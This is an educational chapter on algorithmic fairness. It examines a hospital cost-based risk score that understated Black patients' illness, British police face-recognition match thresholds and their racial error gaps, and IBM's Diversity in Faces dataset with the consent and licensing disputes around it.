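The labels in a training set can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. This happened with a commercial score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, which was trained to predict cost instead of illness. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, even though the score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. More records of Black patients would not have fixed this. Outside researchers can rarely trace such a fault to its cause, but this team had the score's inputs, outputs and training target. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the article in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a reader for data science students.

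### Choosing patients for extra care

Many American hospitals and insurers run care-management programs for people with complicated illnesses, offering dedicated nurses and additional primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so a hospital would ideally give them to the patients whom the program would help most. That benefit is hard to estimate because nobody can observe how the same patient would have done without the program. Developers of patient-scoring algorithms therefore assume that patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and try to predict need. By industry estimates in 2019, such algorithms scored about 200 million people a year in the United States.

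The study covered insured primary-care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The score ranked patients each year using the previous year's insurance claims, which included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the program. The hospital referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether they would benefit.

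Obermeyer told the US Senate in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024) that insurance records have no variable called "future health needs". The developer instead trained the model to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. This was reasonable in some ways, because sick people usually cost more, claims record spending precisely, and one purpose of the programs is to save money.

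### Equal costs and unequal illness

A score is calibrated across two groups for some quantity if members of both groups with the same score have the same average value of that quantity. This score was close to calibrated for cost, but not for illness:

| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
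| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At the score where patients automatically qualified, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Laboratory and clinic measurements also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

The reason was that Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. When Obermeyer and colleagues compared people with the same specific conditions, the gap fell to $1,144, so about a third of it came from having different illnesses. The health system also spent less on specialists and inpatient surgery for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Even with insurance, poorer patients may struggle to get care because they lack transport or can't take time off work,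 and some Black patients distrust doctors or get worse treatment from them. In a randomised trial that the researchers cite, Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

Simple averages would not have revealed the bias. Black patients cost more per year than white patients on average, $8,442 against $7,540, because they had more active conditions, 1.9 against 1.2. Their average score was also slightly higher, at the 52nd percentile against the 50th. The bias is visible only when one compares the health of Black and white patients with the same score, or the costs of those who are equally ill.

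In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-examined the case using synthetic records released by the original team. They converted the score into a prediction of chronic illness and found no detectable error overall. But the prediction underestimated illness in roughly the sickest third of yearly patient records and overestimated it in the rest. Black patients were overrepresented in that third, and the prediction error also differed by race within it. Some of the harm therefore fell on very sick patients of both races, and Black patients suffered more of it partly because a larger share of them were very sick.

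### Two equally sick patients

An invented example shows why better predictions of cost would not have helped. Ann and Beth have the same five chronic conditions. Ann sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $3,000 a year per condition, or $15,000 in total. Beth can't easily get time off work, and her care costs $2,400 per condition, or $12,000 in total. Suppose their costs stay the same next year, the model predicts them perfectly, and the program takes everyone with a predicted cost above $14,000. Ann gets a place, but Beth would need a sixth condition to qualify.

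More generally, if a health system spends k dollars per condition on a group, a perfect cost score of R corresponds to R/k conditions. At the same score,

Black patients' conditions / white patients' conditions = k for white patients / k for Black patients

In this simplified model, the observed 4.8 and 3.8 conditions would arise if the system spent 79 cents on a Black patient for every dollar it spent on an equally sick white patient. The formula does not include the number of Black patients in the training set. Adding thousands of patients like Beth would only give the model more evidence that such patients cost less.

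The choice of features does affect how the model ranks patients. If the developer removed past spending and left only the number of conditions, the model could not distinguish Ann from Beth. With equal numbers of patients like each of them in the training data, it would predict $13,500 for both. That would forecast cost less accurately but correctly rank the two women as equal in need. The real score used detailed past costs, so it could rank Beth lower. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to this case to study how the choice of risk factors affects which patients a program selects.

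### Retraining on other targets

Obermeyer's team then trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. The training patients were the same each time, and only the target changed. One model predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. These are the results for the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

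| Training target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The model trained on chronic conditions captured less of the total cost but almost as much of the avoidable cost, so a hospital that wanted to prevent emergencies would have lost little by using it. The number of Black patients in the training data never changed, which is strong evidence that underrepresentation was not the cause. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* supports the same conclusion with a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients. The choice between these three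 targets still mattered in that sample, which was large enough to identify the least biased one.

In a simulation, the researchers swapped a white patient above the 97th percentile with a Black patient below it whenever the white patient was healthier, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation overstates what a new target could achieve, because it used patients' actual conditions that year, which would not be known in advance, and never replaced a healthier white patient with a sicker white one. The retrained model's share of 26.7% is a more realistic estimate.

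### How developers choose a target

Problem formulation means turning a vague aim, such as "find the patients with the greatest needs", into something a model can predict. For *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) studied how this happens in practice, and one of them spent six months as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company. One of the company's subsidiaries sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted loans, and its managers wanted to improve the quality of these leads.

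The team first defined a good lead as someone a particular dealer would finance. But few dealers shared their decisions, so there was too little data to predict them. The company had approximate credit scores for about 10% of its leads, and its analysts believed that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting a loan, so the team redefined a good lead as someone with a score above 500. It had replaced quality with the ability to get a loan, that ability with dealers' decisions, and those decisions with a credit score, each easier to measure than the last. The models did little better than chance near the cut-off, and the company halted the project.

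These definitions would have affected borrowers differently. Matching people to dealers by past decisions would have given most borrowers some chance of a loan, but it would also have preserved any prejudice in those decisions. A cut-off of 500 might have led dealers to consider people they had previously overlooked, but it would have excluded everyone below it, including some people dealers had been willing to finance. The team never explicitly discussed these ethical differences, and the availability and price of data had much more influence on what it tried to predict. This account covers one project in detail, but the researchers saw similar patterns in other projects at the company.

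The health-care score also used need as a proxy for benefit, and spending as a proxy for need. Predicting chronic conditions instead of spending fixes only the second problem. A patient with six stable conditions may gain less from a nurse's help than one with two that are getting worse. Diagnoses are also an imperfect measure of need. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* warns that doctors may underdiagnose patients from racial and ethnic minorities. If that happened at this hospital, a count of diagnosed conditions would understate how sick its Black patients were, and the real gap in illness would be larger than 4.8 to 3.8.

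### Biased data or the wrong target

Pre-existing bias was clearly part of the cause. If the health system had spent the same amount on equally sick Black and white patients, predicted cost would have been a much fairer guide to need. Defenders of the data explanation can also quote the original study, in which Obermeyer and his co-authors regard the problem as a form of label bias and conclude that "we must change the data we feed the algorithm", specifically the labels.

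The spending records could all have been correct, unlike the labels that researchers flipped in experiments. The records were false only if read as measures of need. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) makes the related point that spending forecasts can inform an insurer's pricing and still be the wrong basis for allocating care. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* classifies the fault as a mismatch between the target and its proxy (a measurable stand-in), not as model bias in the conventional sense. Barocas and Selbst had already, similarly, listed the target variable as a source of discrimination.

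The disparity depended on both unequal access to care and the choice of cost as the prediction target. Predicting cost would have done much less harm if patients had had equal access to care, and a different target would have made the selection less unequal even with the same history of unequal access. Distinguishing the two causes matters mainly for the remedy, because a software company can choose another target but cannot undo unequal access to medicine.

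The mismatch is also easy to miss in testing. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) treats the choice of target as a separate stage of development and describes checking whether a proposed target predicts related outcomes. Cost would probably pass this check, since the 3% of patients with the highest predicted costs had 10.5% of all active chronic conditions. A test can find the problem only if it compares the score with a measure of need that does not come from the training label. *RISED* (2026), an evaluation framework for medical AI, requires this comparison and treats the equity result as inconclusive if no such measure exists.

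### The vendor and the regulators

After the researchers contacted the company that made the score, it repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients from across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, so the problem was not limited to one hospital. The researchers and the company then replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the same patients, features and training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They planned to build an improved version into a future product, but the article describes only this test.

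GovTech's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* identifies the product as Impact Pro, sold by Optum. Optum is a division of UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the largest US health insurer. On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. The company replied that the study had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was true but did not answer the criticism that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

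UnitedHealth also argued that the score was only one of many pieces of information and that doctors' knowledge of their patients mattered most, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The hospital's records offer little support for this. Among patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have produced 26.9%.

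Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it, since good practice is to consider more than cost. Using a cost forecast to measure need would be deployment bias in Suresh and Guttag's terms, and would shift some responsibility from Optum to its customers. But Obermeyer later testified that many developers describe their cost predictors as measures of "health risks" or "health needs", so the misuse is hard to blame entirely on hospitals.

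After the study, Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker took up the case and wrote to large insurers. In *Wyden Statement at Finance Committee Hearing on AI in Health Care* (Wyden, 2024), Wyden blamed the score's wide adoption on a lack of oversight and promoted a bill that would require health systems to assess their AI tools regularly for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *As AI adoption in healthcare grows, Senate lawmakers weigh regulation, payment approaches* reports that the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people, had recently told private insurers in the program to check algorithms for bias before using them. In July 2024, New York issued guidance that requires insurers to test for disproportionate effects and look for less biased alternatives. The guidance applies to underwriting and pricing, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias,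 New York State says*, so it would not obviously cover a hospital's choice of patients for extra care.

### Cost as a target since 2019

Obermeyer told the Senate in 2024 that many of the biased algorithms were still in use. He wanted public insurance programs to pay for an algorithm only if its developer stated plainly what it predicts and it proved accurate on independent data, both overall and within protected groups. This proposal would not require buyers to inspect a model's training data or inner workings.

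More recent evidence is indirect. *Patient foundation model for risk stratification in low-risk overweight patients* (2026) evaluates a research model partly by the share of medical costs that its highest-ranked patients accounted for, and calls this a standard evaluation for insurers' risk models. The model's top quarter of patients accounted for 39.3% of costs, compared with 22.7% for the top quarter by body mass index. This suggests that cost remains a common measure of success, but it does not show how many hospitals still use predicted cost to choose patients for extra care.

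Language models may now also influence which outcome an algorithm is built to predict. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour. In their own experiments, they asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for predicting risk in health care, child welfare and employment. They tested whether the code ignored the effect of past treatment on recorded outcomes. Patients who received intensive care may have done well because of it, so a risk model trained on their records can wrongly predict that similar patients need little help. The experiments did not test whether the language models would object to the related mistake of using cost as a substitute for need.

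Without guidance, none of the health-care programs written by the six older models avoided this mistake, and only 2% of those written by the five newer models did. In 40% of the newer models' health-care responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not deal with it. When the researchers described the intervention and how staff would use the predictions, nearly all of the newer models' programs estimated the right quantity.

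## The UK Police National Database and the choice of match threshold

In a test, the hospital score's vendor greatly reduced the score's racial disparity by changing what it predicted while keeping the same patients. British police made an even simpler change in 2024, when they raised the threshold above which their face-search software reports a possible match. This greatly reduced the software's bias, but they reversed the decision a month later.

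The software searches the Police National Database, which combines records from all 43 forces in England and Wales with those of Police Scotland and several other agencies. The database holds about 19 million custody photographs, taken when police detain people. When investigators have an image of an unknown person, perhaps from CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media, a trained operator submits it as a probe. An algorithm from the German company Cognitec compares the probe with the photographs and lists the most similar. The operator checks the list and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer, who should find other evidence before acting. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the algorithm, police run around 25,000 searches a month and treat the results as intelligence, not evidence.

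The searches became common only recently. Wilding (2026), in *The rise of facial recognition policing*, counts 3,360 in 2014, nearly 20,000 in 2021 and 85,000 in 2022, after an upgrade to the algorithm. Home Office tests in 2022 found that the new version returned seven times as many correct matches as the old one, but that false positives were higher for women than for men.

### The National Physical Laboratory's test

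The Home Office commissioned a fuller test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, and published the results in December 2025. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches for 401 volunteers, who came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. The gallery held about 180,000 real custody photographs, with about 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and white). "Asian" here mainly means people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi background.

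In 3,513 searches, the gallery contained another photograph of the volunteer, which the software should have returned. In another 3,914, the gallery contained no photograph of the volunteer, so anyone the software returned was the wrong person. One of these searches counts as a false positive if any of its roughly 180,000 comparisons scores above the threshold.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold it also returns a list of strangers whenever the person is not in the gallery. The laboratory therefore measured both rates at five thresholds:

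| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, white | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| False positives, Asian | 43.7% | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| False positives, Black | 51.0% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| False positives, Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| False positives, Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
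| True positives, everyone | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

Most news reports used the figures for 0.80, where the rate for Black subjects was more than 100 times the rate for white subjects. The laboratory chose that threshold for its significance tests because the differences at 0.85 were too small to assess. The difference at 0.80 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the ratio is imprecise. There were roughly 1,640 searches for white volunteers, so their rate of 0.04% probably represents a single false match, and a second would have halved the ratio.

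### The setting the police use

The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, refused to say what threshold the police use. The Home Office has said only that, at the setting the police use, the algorithm finds a true match in over 99% of searches if the person is in the gallery, and that it is more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". In the laboratory's results, this true positive rate was 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and 97.4% at 0.85. If the Home Office took its figure from these results, the police were using a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are at least as large as those reported in the news.

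Even if the threshold were public, the test would not give the error rates in real use. The police gallery is about 100 times as large as the laboratory's. At a threshold of 0.80, the overall false positive rate in the test was 2.7%. By the usual formula for gallery searches, it would rise to about 94% with 19 million photographs, though some algorithms don't follow that formula. The volunteers' photographs were also mostly sharp and well posed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while investigators often have only a blurred still. The laboratory warns that image quality can change the scores, so the police may need different thresholds for different kinds of image.

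### One threshold and two groups

An invented example shows what raising a shared threshold does when two groups' scores differ slightly. When police search for somebody who is not in the gallery, the software finds the most similar stranger. Suppose this stranger's score averages 0.60 in searches for people from group A and 0.66 for group B. Suppose also that when the person is in the gallery, the correct photograph's score averages 0.90 for both groups, and that all these scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.06.

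| Threshold | False positives, A | False positives, B | True matches missed, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.78 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.84 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 15.9% |

Raising the threshold from 0.72 to 0.84 shrinks the gap in false positive rates from 13.6 percentage points to about 0.13, but the software then misses 16% of true matches. The ratio between the groups' rates also grows, from 7 to about 43, because A's rate falls faster than B's. In the laboratory's results, the gap between Black and white subjects also fell, from 39 points at a threshold of 0.70 to 5 at 0.80, while the ratio rose from about 4 to more than 100. A higher threshold can therefore reduce bias by one measure and increase it by another. The difference in points is the better guide to harm because it shows how many additional searches return a wrong person.

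Separate thresholds could equalise the false positive rates. With thresholds of 0.72 for group A and 0.78 for group B, both groups would have a false positive rate of 2.3%, but the software would miss 2.3% of B's true matches and only 0.1% of A's.

The example assumes that true matches score equally well in both groups, but in the laboratory's test they did not. At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false matches, but it missed 17% of true matches for Black men and 1% for Asian men. A miss harms the investigation and perhaps the victim of the crime, but does little harm to the person in the probe image. A very high threshold therefore replaces one accuracy gap with another that affects different people.

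### Who ends up on the list

The person at risk from a false positive is usually not the one in the probe image. It is someone whose custody photograph resembles the probe, and who is usually of the same sex and ethnicity. The groups that police search for most often therefore also affect who is wrongly listed. To estimate this effect, the National Physical Laboratory reweighted its searches to match the make-up of arrests in England and Wales, then looked at the top-ranked stranger in each list:

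| | Share of arrests | Top strangers, no threshold | Top strangers, threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.7% | 4% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7.2% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1.0% | 4% | 9% |
| Black men | 8.6% | 10% | 16% |
| White women | 13.3% | 16% | 14% |
| White men | 69.2% | 47% | 29% |

Without a threshold, every search returns someone, even when the person searched for is not in the gallery. A threshold of 0.70 cuts the share of those searches that return anyone to 13%. It reduces false matches for every group, but most for white men. Per 1,000 such searches, the number in which the top match is a white man falls from 470 to about 38, and the number in which it is a Black woman falls from 40 to about 12.

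The laboratory concludes that the choice of whom to search for can matter more than the algorithm's own bias. When it weighted all six groups equally, Black women were 37% of the top strangers at this threshold, compared with 9% when it weighted them by arrests. But the algorithm's contribution still isn't small, since Black women were only 1% of the arrests. These percentages are only a guide, because the real gallery isn't balanced between groups as the laboratory's was.

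### The threshold change of 2024

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, describes documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. In September 2024, more than a year before the public knew, police chiefs learned from a laboratory review that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The council ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%.

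The council acknowledged in its documents that the change significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex. But police forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month.

At 25,000 searches a month, the fall from 56% to 14% would mean 10,500 fewer searches a month with a possible match. Forces counted these as lost leads, but the percentages do not show how many pointed to the right person. In the laboratory's test, even the strictest threshold kept 92% of the true matches. If investigators' images were as good as the volunteers', most of the lost leads would have been wrong. With worse images, true matches would have had lower scores, and the higher threshold could have removed many useful leads. To justify the reversal, the forces needed to show how many of the additional leads had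 produced a confirmed identification.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology was useful only if its users accepted racial and gender bias. He told Wilding and Boffey that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and that wrong matches also waste police time. Emily Keaney, deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data-protection regulator, complained in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the regulator had only just heard of the bias, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and the police.

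### Human review of the matches

The forces argued that the lower threshold posed little risk because people, not software, decide whom to arrest. The Home Office similarly points out that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both check every possible match. The laboratory did not test this safeguard, which it put outside the scope of its work.

Careful checking would reduce wrongful arrests, but it would not necessarily make them more equal between groups. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for Black women and 1,000 for Black men, none of whom are in the gallery, and the software has the error rates from the test at 0.80. It returns strangers in 99 of the searches for women and 4 of those for men. If reviewers wrongly accept 5% of these matches in each group, about 1 in 200 searches for women leads to a wrong identification, compared with 1 in 5,000 for men. The reviewers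 have removed 95% of the errors, but the ratio between the groups is unchanged. It would narrow only if reviewers were better at rejecting false matches for Black women than for Black men. Rejecting false matches is also hard, because the software has picked the strangers for their resemblance to the probe.

By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to the council's documents. Two months later, Hampshire officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a British Asian software engineer from Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town more than 100 miles away that he had never visited. He spent ten hours in a cell. He told Wilding that when the interviewing officers showed him the suspect's picture, they laughed at how little it looked like him. Thames Valley Police, who were investigating the burglary, wrote to him that the arrest "may have been the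 result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force denied racial profiling, saying officers had made their own visual assessment. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* also quotes police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, who had warned in December that if nobody had been harmed, this was "more by luck than design".

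One arrest cannot show that the algorithm's bias caused it, since the software also returns wrong matches for white men, but it does show that human review can fail badly. Review also failed at South Wales Police, where officers wrongly arrested a Black man whom the software had ranked only 32nd by similarity in a list of suggested matches. The force paid him damages in November 2025.

At the Home Office's request, the police inspectorate examined the system and reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account, quotes the inspectors' finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". (RFR is retrospective facial recognition, the search of existing images.) Some investigators did too little to corroborate a possible match,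 and in a small number of cases officers took inappropriate action because they relied too heavily on one. Operators had also submitted probe images that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

These findings weaken the forces' argument considerably, because it depended on reviewers following their training. The Police Chiefs' Council said it was committed to responsible use and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities". CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, gives the inspectorate's count as 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match, compared with 56% in 2024. The two percentages may not be strictly comparable, but they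 are no evidence that forces had returned to a stricter threshold.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested it with the same volunteers and much the same gallery, and *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports far better results. Idemia's scores are on a different scale from the old algorithm's. No photograph scored above 3,051 in searches for people who were not in the gallery, and the correct photograph never scored below 3,981 in searches for people who were. Any threshold between those two scores therefore gave no errors for any group, so the test showed no trade-off between false positives and missed matches.

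Outside that range, Idemia's accuracy gaps reappear, though they are smaller than Cognitec's. At a threshold of 2,212, Idemia's false positive rate was 2.0% overall, 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women, but its differences by ethnicity were not statistically significant. Cognitec at 0.80 had a similar overall rate, 2.7%, but its rates for the same two groups were 9.9% and 0.1%. At a much stricter threshold, 7,727, Idemia missed 9.8% of true matches for Black women and 4.7% for Black men. Cognitec at 0.90 had missed a higher share for Black men than for Black women.

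The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls the new algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The test doesn't prove that, because it included only about 590 searches for Black women who were not in the gallery, and a perfect result in that many searches is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.5%. With 19 million photographs and worse probes, the two ranges of scores might also overlap. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia results was more careful, and said only that there are settings at which performance does not vary significantly between groups.

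That summary also leaves later changes to the settings to the police, as a matter of operational policy. If the error-free range disappears in real use, forces will face the same choice as in 2024, with the same incentive to prefer more leads. They have not yet had to make that choice. In December 2025 the Home Office planned an operational trial for early 2026, but in November 2026 it said forces could start adopting the algorithm in 2027.

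### Plans for new law

Britain has no specific statute on police face recognition, which the inspectors thought made it harder for forces to know what safeguards they needed. In November 2026 the government announced that it would create one. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes a single independent body that could monitor compliance and enforce standards. In extreme cases the body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. Police would have to follow a statutory code of practice, and any such technology would need independent testing for bias by age, gender and race.

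A testing requirement would not by itself have prevented the 2024 reversal, which came after a test had found the bias. It could also easily be met in a misleading way, because the same algorithm can pass at one threshold and fail at another. Even the Cognitec software had no false positives at a threshold of 0.90. Effective rules would have to cover the threshold that forces use and require a new assessment when they change it.

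William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of biometrics. He supports the plans but wants more detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks who will judge whether a particular application is effective and acceptable, how national technical standards will emerge, and whether the new body will have enough money. He expects the answers in a Police Reform Bill, which the government has not yet put before Parliament.

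### Training data as a possible cause

The laboratory tested finished products and did not examine either company's training data. Its results show whom the software wrongly flags. They are compatible with the data explanation but are not evidence for it. Cognitec may have trained its algorithm on too few Black women. A shortage of Black faces in general would explain the results less well, since the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.80 was only 0.4% for Black men.

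The laboratory's gallery had equal numbers of people from each combination of sex and ethnicity, so its composition is a less likely cause of the differences between those groups. It was not balanced by age. About half of the photographs showed people between 22 and 40, so a 25-year-old had far more people of a similar age to be confused with than a 60-year-old did. Volunteers aged 21 to 29 had a false positive rate of 5.2% at a threshold of 0.80, compared with 0.1% for those aged 42 and over. Part of this gap may come from the gallery rather than from training.

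Idemia's better results do not show whether training data caused the gaps either, because the two products also differ in design and age, and only presumably in training data. The Cognitec version that police use dates from 2020, and the company has updated the software several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. An upgrade might have narrowed the gaps years ago, whatever their cause.

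The police were using the older model, and the number of people it wrongly flagged depended heavily on the match threshold, which they controlled. The model's training was the same before, during and after the month of the higher threshold. A defender of the data explanation can say that adjusting the threshold only manages a trade-off that a better-trained model would avoid. Idemia's results support the view that a better model can avoid it, at least on good photographs.

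It also depended on which photographs the police kept. Choudhury's custody photograph dated from 2021, when he was attacked on a night out and police mistook him for a suspect. They released him without charge but kept the picture. A judge ruled in 2012 that police were unlawfully keeping photographs of people they had released without charge. In 2026 the inspectors found that forces still held custody images they should have deleted.

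## IBM's Diversity in Faces and the objections to collecting more faces

If a model makes more mistakes about some people because its training data contained too few of them, the obvious remedy is to collect more of their faces. IBM, one of the companies named in the Gender Shades audit, accepted that reasoning. It wrote in *IBM Research releases 'Diversity in Faces' dataset to advance study of fairness* (2019) that "the heart of the problem is not with the AI technology itself" but with how developers train it. In January 2019 it released Diversity in Faces, a set of measurements of about a million faces that it hoped would help researchers assemble more representative data. Two months later people were complaining that IBM had never asked their permission, and by January 2020 the download link was gone.

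### Measuring a million faces

Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity in Faces*, first checked who appeared in existing face datasets. These are some of their figures:

| | Women | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 22.5% | 18.8% |
| CelebA | 58.1% | 14.2% |
| IMDB-Face | 45.0% | 12.0% |
| AgeDB | 40.6% | 5.4% |
| UTKFace | 47.8% | 35.6% |
| Pilot Parliaments Benchmark | 44.6% | 46.4% |

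The last column is only a rough comparison, because the datasets' makers defined darker skin differently. The IBM team took for granted that skewed training data produces biased models, an assumption Bowyer's group later questioned.

The photographs came from YFCC-100M, a list of about 100 million pictures uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr. Yahoo, which owned Flickr, released the list in 2014. The team kept only pictures with a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse a work on stated terms. Software located the faces, and the team discarded any that were blurred, turned away from the camera or smaller than 50 by 50 pixels, leaving about 970,000. The team did not select faces for variety, so the mix of people should roughly match Flickr's, and Merler and colleagues concede that it is "not completely balanced".

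What they offered was a way to measure variety. IBM distributed links to the pictures along with 47 numbers for each face, calculated by ten methods from earlier research. Twenty-eight of the numbers are distances and proportions, such as the width of the nose divided by its length. The others cover symmetry, contrast, skin colour, age, sex, pose and resolution. For skin colour the team used an angle that software can calculate from any colour photograph:

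angle = arctan((L − 50)/b) × 180/π

L is the brightness of the skin and b is its yellowness, and lighter skin gives a larger angle. If L is 65 and b is 15, the angle is 45°. If the same person stands in the shade and L falls to 50 while b stays the same, the angle falls to 0°. A dataset balanced by this measure could therefore include many white people photographed in poor light.

Crowd workers labelled the faces almost evenly as men and women, but a neural network's scores for sex, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.27. An accurate classifier's scores for an even split should average about 0.5, so the network's scores were evidently skewed towards one sex. Merler and colleagues had warned that the network was "not likely to be fair" because its own training data was narrow. Anyone who trained a classifier on those scores to correct underrepresentation would have introduced label bias.

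To summarise variety, the team borrowed formulas that ecologists use to describe species. If p is the share of faces in each of S categories, then

H = −Σ p ln p, and evenness = H / ln S

Evenness is 1 when every category is equally common. With two categories, it is 0.47 if one contains 90% of the faces. The 28 distances and proportions all scored at least 0.99, compared with 0.91 for skin colour and 0.82 for the network's age estimates. Merler and colleagues inferred that the facial measurements capture differences that age and gender miss. That may be true, but these scores are poor evidence for it, because evenness depends on where researchers draw the category boundaries. For example, a dataset of only Finns would score 1 for nose width if each category covered an equal number of them.

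### The photographers' objections

In March 2019 NBC News told some of the photographers what IBM had done with their pictures. Raicu writes in *Diverse Faces, Diverse Lenses*, a Santa Clara University case study, that the reporter found it almost impossible to get a picture removed. Photographers had to email IBM links to the pictures, but IBM gave them no easy way to find out which ones it had used. Removal did not affect copies IBM had already sent out, and about 250 organisations had requested access.

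NBC said in a headline that IBM had "scraped" the photographs without consent. HealthBlawg's *IBM's Facial Recognition Database* (2019) called this hyperbole, because the photographers had licensed them. That is a fair answer about copyright, but it doesn't address the consent of the people in the pictures. Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, had uploaded a photograph of a friend's family eating ice cream, including two small daughters who had licensed nothing. She told CNN, in a story CBS News carried as *If Your Image Is Online, It Might Be Training Facial-Recognition AI*, that she would have felt differently "if anybody had asked at all". Ryan Merkley, then head of Creative Commons, said that its licences were not designed to protect privacy or research ethics.

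Another complaint concerned copyright. Harvey (2021), in *IBM Diversity in Faces*, points out that many of the photos' licences require credit to the photographer, which IBM did not give. "Party", "family" and "wedding" were among the ten most common tags on the pictures Harvey analysed.

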